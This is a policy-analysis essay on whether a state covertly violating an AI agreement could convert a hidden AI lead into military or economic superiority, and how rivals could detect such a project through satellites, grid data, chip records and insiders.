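The political scientist James Fearon describes the obstacles to turning an AI lead into military superiority in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if AI came up with a brilliant way to make drone swarms work, people would still have to make a thousand small decisions to set up factories and production processes, and the armed forces would have to make thousands more before they could use the drones in battle. The people making these decisions have different goals and don't share everything they know. Fearon thinks these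 are political and organizational problems that a smarter AI cannot simply solve.

Outsiders would see some of the steps much more easily than others.

| Step | What it requires | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Computing power and engineering data | Almost nothing |
| Prototypes and testing | Workshops, test ranges and repeated attempts | Tests of missiles, satellites and aircraft, but few tests of small drones or components |
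| Production | Factories, materials, suppliers and electricity | New buildings and large orders, though not always what they are for |
| Deployment | Bases, launch sites and satellites in orbit | Most large systems |
| Training and doctrine | Exercises, new procedures and trust in the system | Large exercises, but little of what happens inside headquarters |

AI helps most with design, the step that is easiest to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new weapon normally takes ten years, four for design and six for testing, production and training. Even if AI made design instantaneous, the weapon would still take six years. To reach Aschenbrenner's tenfold pace, the state would have to complete all of these steps in one year.

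Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more optimistic about AI's effect on production. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, even without progress in robotics, because much of the work in aerospace is intellectual. The evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development, 21% to 22% on administration and sales, and the remaining 31% to 51% on production and delivery.

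If AI eliminated the first two costs, the companies would spend a half to a third as much. For a tenfold saving, they would also have to cut the cost of production and delivery by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale gives a reason to think some of this is possible. A star tracker, which determines the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But part of the difference pays for testing, which uses real equipment and takes time. A tenfold saving is therefore possible but optimistic. Pimpale's date also leaves rivals years to notice what is being built.

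Better command needs less hardware than new weapons, but it needs more people. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that states usually take much longer to test a technology and change their doctrine and bureaucracy than to make the breakthrough. Iskander Rehman writes in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb them has often mattered more than its ability to invent them.

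Secrecy would make it harder to turn an AI lead into military superiority, because every officer who used the hidden model could reveal it. The Soviet virus institute Vector could operate while only about 30 people knew its secret, but an army could not use a model to manage its supplies or coordinate its units if only 30 officers knew the model existed.

A small team with a hidden model could, however, use it to analyze intelligence. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and the model could search this material without any new satellites. Winter-Levy warns that rivals might not know such a breakthrough in analysis had happened, whereas they would notice if a state filled the oceans with sensors.

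### Attacks through software

Cyber attack is the main way to use an AI lead without building anything that outsiders can see. A model that finds flaws in other people's programs needs no factory or test range, and its owner can keep the flaws secret. Anthropic's Claude Mythos found such flaws in 2026. Pimpale doubts that attackers could use this ability to take over a nuclear power's early-warning system outright, but thinks they could confuse or delay it, or make its owner trust it less.

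A stock of software flaws does not grow indefinitely, because the software's owners are looking for them too. Suppose a covert project finds 100 usable flaws in a rival's networks each year, and the rival repairs a third of the open ones each year. The project's stock levels off at 300, where it loses 100 a year and gains 100, so its advantage is limited. The stock would keep growing only if the project improved faster at finding flaws than its rival did at repairing them.

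Rivals that obeyed the agreement would still have the models it allowed, and far more computers to run them on than the covert project had. They could use these to search their own code for flaws. The covert project's lasting advantage would then be limited to flaws that only its better model could find.

Attackers also cannot easily tell whether a cyber attack will work. They cannot try it on the real target without risking discovery, and if they test it on a copy of a secret military network, the copy is only as accurate as their knowledge of that network. To strike at a chosen moment, they would probably have to stay inside the network for a long time, which gives the defenders more chances to find them. Fearon adds that disabling communications is usually temporary, so an attacker would have to follow up with conventional or nuclear forces before the defender recovered.

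A state that could shut down a rival's military networks while protecting its own would have a great advantage at the start of a war. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. Using the same flaws in those networks to spy is safer, since it leaves the rival's systems running. A covert project could also steal algorithms or model weights to speed up its own research. Such theft comes closer to a compounding advantage than any other use of a secret lead.

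### How to use a lead without revealing it

For almost everything else, a cheater would struggle to use its lead without exposing it. A lead that rivals don't know about gives the state no leverage in a negotiation. If it reveals the lead to make a threat, rivals can start on countermeasures, resume their own AI research or try to sabotage the project. If it says nothing and builds weapons, outsiders will see the tests and factories. It could attack without warning, but it would be risking its survival on weapons it had never used in a war.

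A state that cheated on an AI agreement would have one way to soften the dilemma, because the agreement would limit AI models but not necessarily missiles, satellites or drones. The state could openly build weapons that its secret model had designed, and credit its engineers or the AI that the agreement allowed. Germany similarly used Lufthansa as cover for air force training. Rivals might never prove that a covert project existed, and their own AI research would stay restrained.

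Other states could still respond to weapons designed by a secret AI without knowing who or what designed them. A state that usually took ten years to develop a missile would also attract suspicion if it produced five new missiles in two years.

Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. Suppose rivals notice a new weapon when work on the factory begins, three years before the weapon is ready in large numbers. If a countermeasure takes two years, they will have it in time. If AI cuts those three years to one, the cheater gets a year of superiority. A breakthrough in intelligence analysis could give the cheater a longer period of superiority, because rivals would not start adapting until they learned of it.

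A year of superiority might be enough for a limited war. Fearon suggests that China could use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and notes that adopting drones quickly helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers overall, because attackers must cross open ground while improved sensors and weapons search for them. A cheater could still gain something very valuable from a limited war, such as disputed territory, but far less than world domination.

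### What it would take to disarm a nuclear rival

Fearon argues that a state that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, even for an attacker with swarms of AI-controlled drones. To gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, an attacker would therefore probably have to disarm it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who spoke to 80,000 Hours alongside Winter-Levy, describes three ways to do this: destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launches.

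An attacker would need extraordinary reliability to destroy a rival's entire nuclear force at once. Suppose the rival has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile missile launchers on land, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 33% chance of destroying all 110. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.95% chance against each target. In practice the chances would be linked, since an excellent sensor network might find every submarine, or an unexpected decoy might save them all. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so even one surviving submarine could be catastrophic for the attacker.

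Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely works through seawater, and modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale imagines large fleets of satellites that would use radar to find submarines' surface wakes, and lasers to detect submarines up to 200 meters down. The wakes are detectable only in certain conditions and the lasers need clear weather, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine once a satellite had found it. Most of today's drones lack the endurance for this, and communicating secretly is difficult for them.

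AI could probably help an attacker more against mobile launchers. States already have many pictures of these trucks, and a model could search satellite images for them much faster than people can. The attacker would have to bombard a much smaller area to be sure of hitting each one. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, netting over roads, and trucks that drive faster.

Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system that passes launch authority to lower levels if an attack cuts off the leadership.

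Missile defense would have to stop whatever survived, within the half hour or so that a missile takes to fly between Russia and the United States. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop an attack the size of North Korea's arsenal, but not Russia's. Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defense cheaper. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the price of the interceptor needed to stop it from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make an interceptor as expensive as a missile. Cheap decoys would then give the attacker the advantage again.

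The defender does not need advanced AI to keep its deterrent. Lawfare points out that warheads and long-range missiles can run on 1950s technology. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city or carried by an underwater drone. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a warhead across an ocean.

The Cold War offers some evidence of how much an intelligence advantage can achieve. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realize. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy says this advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible, because the United States would have had to destroy the Soviet Union's other nuclear weapons at the same time.

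Analysts disagree about whether an attacker needs complete success. Many academics think that if AI let the United States destroy 90% of Russia's weapons, the other 10% would still make an attack pointless. American policy has long placed more value on limiting the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A ruthless or desperate government might accept losses that others would not. But it would still have to trust an estimate from a system it could never fully test, and an error could lead to its own destruction.

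The experts' forecasts differ mainly in how much change they expect from AI. Fearon thinks a reliable disarming strike is unlikely unless AI can do something like control people's minds. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly agree, but say that very fast AI progress could change that. Pimpale thinks a state with a large AI lead could make such a strike realistic by carrying out several huge projects at once, including putting tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

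Nobody could hide projects like those. Rivals could watch the attacker build most of what it needed, so a covert AI lead is a poor route to the kind of disarming strike that Pimpale describes. A hidden model that analyzed existing data or broke into command networks would be harder to notice. It could not destroy a submarine by itself, but it would be more dangerous to a rival that had neglected its defenses.

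### What the American atomic monopoly gained

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. These four years are the closest thing to a historical test of how much a state gains when it alone has a revolutionary weapon.

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, and Japan surrendered within days. The American nuclear monopoly achieved much less against the Soviet Union. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union began blockading West Berlin, which it continued for almost a year. The monopoly did not prevent the blockade, though it may have discouraged the Soviets from attacking the aircraft that supplied the city.

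The United States also did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting a bomb. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. The United States had only a few dozen bombs when the Berlin blockade began, and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. The monopoly was far from a decisive strategic advantage, though it might have become one if it had lasted longer and the arsenal had kept growing.

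A secret AI lead would be weaker than the atomic monopoly in two ways. Everyone knew about the bomb, so the United States could benefit from other countries' fear of it without making a threat. The Soviet Union also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with at the time, while the most likely rivals of a covert AI project already have them.

In other ways, an AI lead might bring more than the American lead in nuclear weapons did. Unlike a bomb, a capable model can speed up the work on its successor. A government that had secretly broken an agreement to get ahead would also be more likely to use its lead than American leaders were in the 1940s. It would probably have thought about how to use that lead before it started cheating, while American leaders built the bomb during a world war and then had to decide what to do with it in peacetime.

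The United States was also able to detect the end of its nuclear monopoly. Within weeks of the Soviet test, paper filters on British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive dust from it. Rehman notes that some senior American officials still refused to believe the monopoly was over until they saw more evidence, and he doubts that anything like those filters will exist for superintelligence. Without them, a covert project would be easier to hide, but a state that had secretly built a superior model could not rule out that its rival had done the same. If it attacked, it might discover that it had never had a lead.

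## Could an AI lead let one economy outgrow its rivals in secret?

A country might also dominate its rivals without attacking anyone, by growing much richer than all of them combined. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay Davidson calls speculative. RAND, an American research organization, published a mathematical model of a similar contest in 2026. Both concern countries that use their AI openly, but a state that breaks an AI agreement has to hide what it has built.

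### When larger economies grow faster

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then spend part of its output on building more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend on building still more, so growth would keep speeding up. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

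Forethought represents accelerating growth with this formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years since the start, and k is a constant that sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. A country's growth rate at any time is k times its output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output, the rest of the world has 40%, and the larger economy grows by 5% a year at first. If starting world output is 100, k is 1/1,200.

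| Year | Larger economy: output | Larger economy: yearly growth rate | Smaller economy: output | Smaller economy: yearly growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% | 40 | 3.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 10% | 60 | 5% | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 20% | 80 | 6.7% | 75% |
| 18 | 600 | 50% | 100 | 8.3% | 86% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 100% | 109 | 9.1% | 92% |

Neither side has better technology in this example, so the larger economy pulls away only because it is larger, and it makes most of its gains in the last few years. The formula gives infinite output after 20 years, so real growth would have to depart from it before then. Davidson thinks an economy with the best possible technology might double in weeks, but he guesses that soon after AI could do all human work, factories and machines would take about a year to double.

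This advantage compounds, but it favors larger economies, and a covert project is small. If k, the growth rate per unit of output, were the same for both, a hidden industry with 1% of its rivals' output would grow at one hundredth of their rate. To gain on them, it would need a k more than 100 times as large as theirs.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

Davidson tests the argument against several objections. One is that countries that trade with each other grow as one large economy, so a country's growth depends on the size of its trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone, the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

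The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might also pass half on its own, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%.

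No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making machines for chip factories. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output by two-thirds, which would leave their shares of world output unchanged. The leading country might accept that loss if its economy were doubling every year. It might also separate gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

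The timing of a break in trade matters more than the essay suggests. In Davidson's formula, growth depends on output, so cutting output to a third also cuts the growth rate to a third. The larger economy in the table has 20 years to go at the start, and a break then would turn them into 60. A break with one year to go would add only two years. A leader would therefore do better to keep trading until late, which means keeping its rivals' goodwill until then.

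Davidson is most convinced by the objection that a leader has to discover new technology, while others can copy it for less. In the 20th century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology that already existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can train their own models on its answers, and customers who buy robots can take them apart.

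The leading country's own companies would spread the technology. AI workers are worth most when they have factories, materials and people to direct, and most of those are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI to a German manufacturer, for example, and the first advanced robots might then come from German factories. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. Davidson is very unsure how hard that would be, and thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to try, by extending their export controls on AI chips.

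### How fast can others copy?

Kokotajlo (2019) responds to the objection about copying in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial revolution, leaks and spying will not speed up as much, because they depend on people and institutions that still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A lead of three years at 10 times the old pace, or four months at 100 times, would equal about 30 years of progress in the industrial era, which Kokotajlo thinks would have been enough to conquer the world.

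Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo expects an AI project to keep its secrets better, because a single organization leaks less than a whole economy and would need secrecy for only a few years. Investors or a government could fund the project during that time, so it would not have to sell anything that others could copy.

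The reply is strongest if the people copying have no comparable AI. Suppose the leader advances at 100 times the normal pace and a human team needs six months to copy a product. By the time the team finishes, the leader has made 50 years' worth of progress. If the team has AI that makes it 20 times as fast, it finishes in nine days, and the leader has made two and a half years' worth. Under an agreement, a cheater's rivals would be like the team with AI, because they could use the AI that the agreement allowed.

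Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the original argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) explains that a lead in ideas can grow while the lead in time does not, as in the earlier example of two developers who automated their research six months apart.

A lead in time can even shrink. If the leading project makes only 10% of the discoveries it uses and takes the rest from public research, faster public research speeds up its rivals nearly as much. Kokotajlo concluded that when many projects contribute to progress, a strong automatic force works against any one of them gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A covert project that depended on published algorithms would face the same difficulty.

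### RAND's model of a widening gap

The RAND model comes from Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead in AI that keeps widening by itself until the follower cannot restore the balance soon enough to matter. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, it concerns income, and Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could turn that advantage into political or military control.

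Sytsma follows three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap is the difference in how widely their economies use it, and the hardware gap is the difference in the computing capacity available to run it. The leader starts with an advantage in all three, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, the gaps change according to three equations, given here in simpler notation:

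yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + p × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = b × deployment gap + q × technology gap − penalty for lack of hardware

yearly change in hardware gap = c × hardware gap + m × income gap

The numbers a, b and c describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative number means the gap closes, because the follower copies or catches up. If a is −0.14, half of the technology gap disappears in five years. If a is positive, better AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap widens by itself, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion. Sytsma assumes that b and c are always negative.

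The other three numbers link the gaps. Wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve the technology (p), better technology encourages wider use (q), and higher income pays for more hardware (m). These links can make the leader pull away even if every gap would close on its own. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if p × q is greater than a × b. With a and b both at −0.2, a × b is 0.04, so the lead grows if p and q are both 0.9 (p × q = 0.81) and disappears if both are 0.1 (p × q = 0.01).

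When hardware is scarce, a leader can deploy only as much AI as its hardware can run. Scarcity slows the leader down, but it also protects the lead if the leader's higher income lets it buy hardware faster than the follower can. The extra hardware lets the leader deploy more AI, which improves the technology and raises the leader's income again.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar combination of causes in a model of a whole economy. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates without limit if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. A small amount of automation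 outside the AI industry can therefore greatly increase growth, but it requires companies in those sectors to use the AI.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma did not know the right values for these numbers, so he ran the model 4,000 times with different ones. The runs covered four lengths of head start and two speeds at which investment responds to new opportunities. In each of the eight combinations, the follower was on course to catch up in 20% to 24% of runs. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining runs, the gap widened so slowly that the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years.

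A longer head start made very large gaps more common. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. The share in which the two economies converged barely changed. Whether the gap closed or widened depended instead on the feedbacks.

Technology feedback was positive in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, and these took about ten years on average. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached that gap without positive feedback, nearly all by reinvesting income in hardware. In a shorter account of the work, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma adds that some intelligence explosions took as little as three years, while the median time without one was about 14.5 years.

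Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its data center construction. The strong version averted 92.8% of the extreme outcomes that did not involve an intelligence explosion, but only 11.5% of those that did. A milder policy, which mostly kept the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, averted 19.3% and 0.8%, respectively. Starting strong denial much earlier averted about a quarter of the extreme outcomes that involved an intelligence explosion.

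The contrast between 11.5% and 92.8% comes partly from how Sytsma defined the policy. Strong denial lowers the technology feedback, a, by 0.06. In a run where a is 0.3, the policy reduces it to 0.24, and the technology gap still widens by itself. A real policy that cut off most of the leader's research compute might reduce a by much more, so the 11.5% figure does not show that an intelligence explosion is unstoppable.

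### Why the shares are not probabilities

These results depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the uncertain numbers, so they should not be read as a 39% to 62% chance of economic domination. Sytsma drew values from each range, with every value equally likely. For the technology feedback, the range was −0.30 to 0.50. Five eighths of that range is above zero, so 62.5% of draws were positive on average. With the ranges Sytsma chose for the other numbers, any positive value makes the leader pull away, so the choice of range guaranteed that more than 60% of the runs would diverge. If the range had been −0.30 to 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive.

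The upper end of the range is also weakly supported. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, then assumed that automated research would make this four times as fast for the leader, that half of software progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would survive copying by others. The result is about 0.5. But this is the speed at which the leader's technology pulls away, whereas a should measure how much that speed depends on the size of the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

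The difference matters because the model measures gaps as logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the ratio between the two sides. If a is 0.5, the technology gap doubles every 1.4 years. If the leader's technology started out twice as good as its rival's, it would be four times as good after 1.4 years and 16 times as good after 2.8.

Sytsma says the results are not forecasts. The model leaves out trade in goods, alliances and failures to control AI, and it assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. The model is useful for showing which feedbacks can make a lead grow and how they affect a follower's options. Those findings can apply to a covert project, but the percentages cannot.

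### Which feedbacks a hidden leader would keep

Secrecy affects the feedbacks in RAND's model very differently.

| Feedback | What it needs | What a covert project would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI speeds up AI research | Chips and a good model | Most of it, within the limits of its hidden chips |
| Wide use improves the technology | Many customers and factories using the AI | Only what its own staff learn, plus data from the country's legal AI industry |
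| Better technology leads to wider use | Sales and public products | Very little, unless the state disguises the source |
| Higher income pays for more hardware | Profits and large purchases of chips | Money from taxes, but few ways to spend it unnoticed |
| Others copy the leader | Products, publications and contact with customers | Little copying of its discoveries, while it can copy its rivals |

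A hidden leader would depend almost entirely on the software feedback that earlier sections examined. It would lose most of the other links that let a lead grow when technology feedback is negative. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, it would also lose the automation of other sectors and the growth in output that pays for research. The returns to research (r) therefore matter even more for a covert project than for an open one.

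Software feedback also works against a project that starts behind. In Sytsma's equation, any existing gap widens when a is positive and closes when a is negative, but the follower does not pass the leader in either case. A covert project could overtake its rivals only because the agreement held them back, an outside advantage that neither RAND nor Davidson included.

Copying would help a covert project catch up with its rivals, but not pull ahead of them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and by copying. In an illustrative case, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying. It still needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows. A covert project could therefore approach an agreement's ceiling fairly quickly using other people's ideas,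 then slow down just as it began to gain a lead.

Davidson doubts that a country leading openly in AI could stop its companies from selling products that rivals would copy. A covert project avoids this problem because it answers to one government and sells nothing, but it also gives up the sales and foreign factories that would have made the cheater's economy grow.

### How much growth a state could disguise

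A state could try to keep some of the growth by using its hidden model in the ordinary economy, under the same cover story as for weapons. But its hidden chips would limit how much work the model could do. The covert project in the earlier example had 2.5 million AI scientists. If each did the work of 16 people, the highest figure in Sytsma's range, they would equal 40 million workers. China has more than 700 million workers, so its labor supply would grow by less than 6% and its output by about 4%. This would also use all of the project's chips, leaving none for research.

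New ideas could be worth much more than extra labor, because a whole economy can use a better battery or a cheaper drug without any more AI chips. But once products based on those ideas are on the market, competitors get the ideas too. The state would have to sell products good enough to raise its growth rate, but not so good or so numerous that other countries asked where they came from.

A state could plausibly disguise a valuable but limited gain from a hidden AI model. If the model added one percentage point a year to growth, the economy would be about 10% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and other governments might easily credit good policy. Ten extra points a year would make it 2.6 times as large, and 26 extra points, the difference in RAND's extreme cases, would make it ten times as large. Other governments would notice growth that fast, because a country can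 publish false statistics but cannot hide its raw material imports, its exports and its new factories.

Building a separate hidden industry would be even harder. In the Forethought essay, Davidson considers whether a single company with a monopoly on the best AI could outgrow the world. A company with $1 trillion worth of factories and machines and a nine-month lead would have to double that stock every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion the rest of the world owns. Davidson would bet against growth that fast soon after AI can do all human work, but later added that it becomes more plausible after a software intelligence explosion.

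A secret industry would start much smaller. If it started at $10 billion, it would have to double about 15 times to reach $400 trillion, which would take 15 years if it doubled every year or 15 months if it doubled every month. Either way, it would become too big to hide long before it was big enough to dominate. Davidson's other source of growth, the energy and materials of space, would require a huge number of rocket launches.

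### From a hidden lead to open growth

A cheater could develop its AI in secret, then reveal it and deploy it throughout the economy, much as Germany trained officers in secret and later expanded its army openly. The years of secret development would then work like the head start in RAND's model.

Such a head start could be hard to see in economic data. In the simulations in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the follower responds only once it notices the income gap. A covert project might produce no income gap until the state began to deploy its AI, and by then the technology gap could be large. A rival that watched only incomes would miss the period when a response works best in the model.

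Once the state went public, it could use its whole economy, a far better starting point than a secret industry. But no country has half of the world's output, so Davidson's objection about trade would fully apply. If the other countries responded by trading only among themselves, a cheater with 25% of world output would face a bloc with 75%. Under Davidson's formula, the cheater would grow faster only if its k were more than three times the bloc's.

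Better AI might well provide that. Suppose the cheater's k is six times as large, so that its economy grows by 10% a year at first and the bloc's by 5%. The cheater then overtakes the bloc after eight years. It has to keep the sixfold advantage throughout, even though its products are now visible and its rivals are free to develop and use the same kind of AI. If automated factories could double every few months, overtaking the bloc would take only a few years, and Kokotajlo's point about the speed of copying would matter much more.

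## Would rivals find out and respond in time?

In January 1961, when governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* what they would do after detecting one. He wrote that even excellent inspectors would not deter a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that Iklé distinguished restorative military measures from punitive ones. An injured state takes restorative measures to regain the position it gave up by signing, for example by resuming its own tests. Punitive measures go further, using a military buildup to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé thought the threat of restoration alone would deter poorly. He described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because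 a violator gains if it isn't caught and loses little if it is.

A compounding advantage makes that bet even better for the cheater, because rivals that only match its pace after it has pulled ahead will stay behind. They have to find the project while it is still weak, or be able to outpace it or slow it down.

Iklé was pessimistic about how governments would respond. He expected injured states to avoid risking their long-term policies over a violation that had already happened. To punish the violator, an injured state would have to make what he called a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defense and risking a faster arms race.

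### What could reveal a running project

A covert project that kept its chips out of the initial count would still use electricity, give off heat and employ people. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW). At that rate, the covert project in the Plan A scenario, which has 500,000 H100e, would need about 650 MW. Chips' performance per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so chips three years newer than the H100 would need about 160 MW for the same performance.

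Satellites can reveal large data centers without the country's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the smallest size that satellites can spot at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e. A data center that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on an ordinary building. They cite a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below.

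Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied clusters of 16 H100s, the size at which one draft treaty would require owners to register them. Such a cluster uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power when they close, so a steady load stands out.

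Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that their sites used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount its meters recorded there, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average.

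These utilities wanted to find the culprits, but a government secretly breaking an AI agreement would control its own grid records and could withhold or falsify them. Parshall's methods would work against it only if foreign inspectors could collect the data themselves or check it independently.

Sales records can show that chips are missing, but not necessarily where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that around a million would still be unaccounted for after further work. That is about 5% of the total, ten times the share that the Plan A team thinks China could hide from a working inspection system.

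Public records also show only a small part of the illegal trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, which would be roughly 450 chips at the same price. Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling to China is more than a thousand times as large.

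People who know about a secret project may be rivals' best source of information about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

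As a rough calculation, suppose each insider has a 0.2% chance per year of exposing a secret project. That rate is compatible with the record of the Soviet virus institute Vector, where about 30 people knew the secret and more than 14 years passed before a defector from another institute revealed the wider program. A project with 500 insiders would then have a 63% chance of exposure in its first year, compared with about 10% for a project with 50. As AI takes over more of the research, a project needs fewer people, so other countries lose some of their best chances of learning about it.

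### How small a project could inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities of about 10,000 H100e or more if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try, inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e with full confidence, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. There has been little research on how well concealment works.

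Parshall is more optimistic. A training run of 10^27 operations, ten times the size of the run in the earlier example, would take 20,000 H100s about two years and use 32 MW. This assumes the chips work far more efficiently than usual. At a more realistic 40% of their maximum speed, the run would need about 40,000 chips and twice the power to finish in the same time. Either way, it would use well over 10 MW. Parshall thinks inspectors with good grid data could look for clusters as small as 16 chips, and that in many scenarios this would take around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as American workplace safety inspectors make.

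The two studies differ mainly in how much access they assume. Parshall assumes inspectors can use detailed records from the whole American grid, and is mostly concerned with private groups that train AI in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider methods that work without the other state's cooperation, but these fail much sooner as facilities get smaller. Requesting access could still help even if a state refused. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

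Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about the computations in data centers, but could probably do so after a few years of serious effort. They consider satellites and spies useful for estimating how much computing power a country has, but of limited use for learning what it computes. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop better ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's help.

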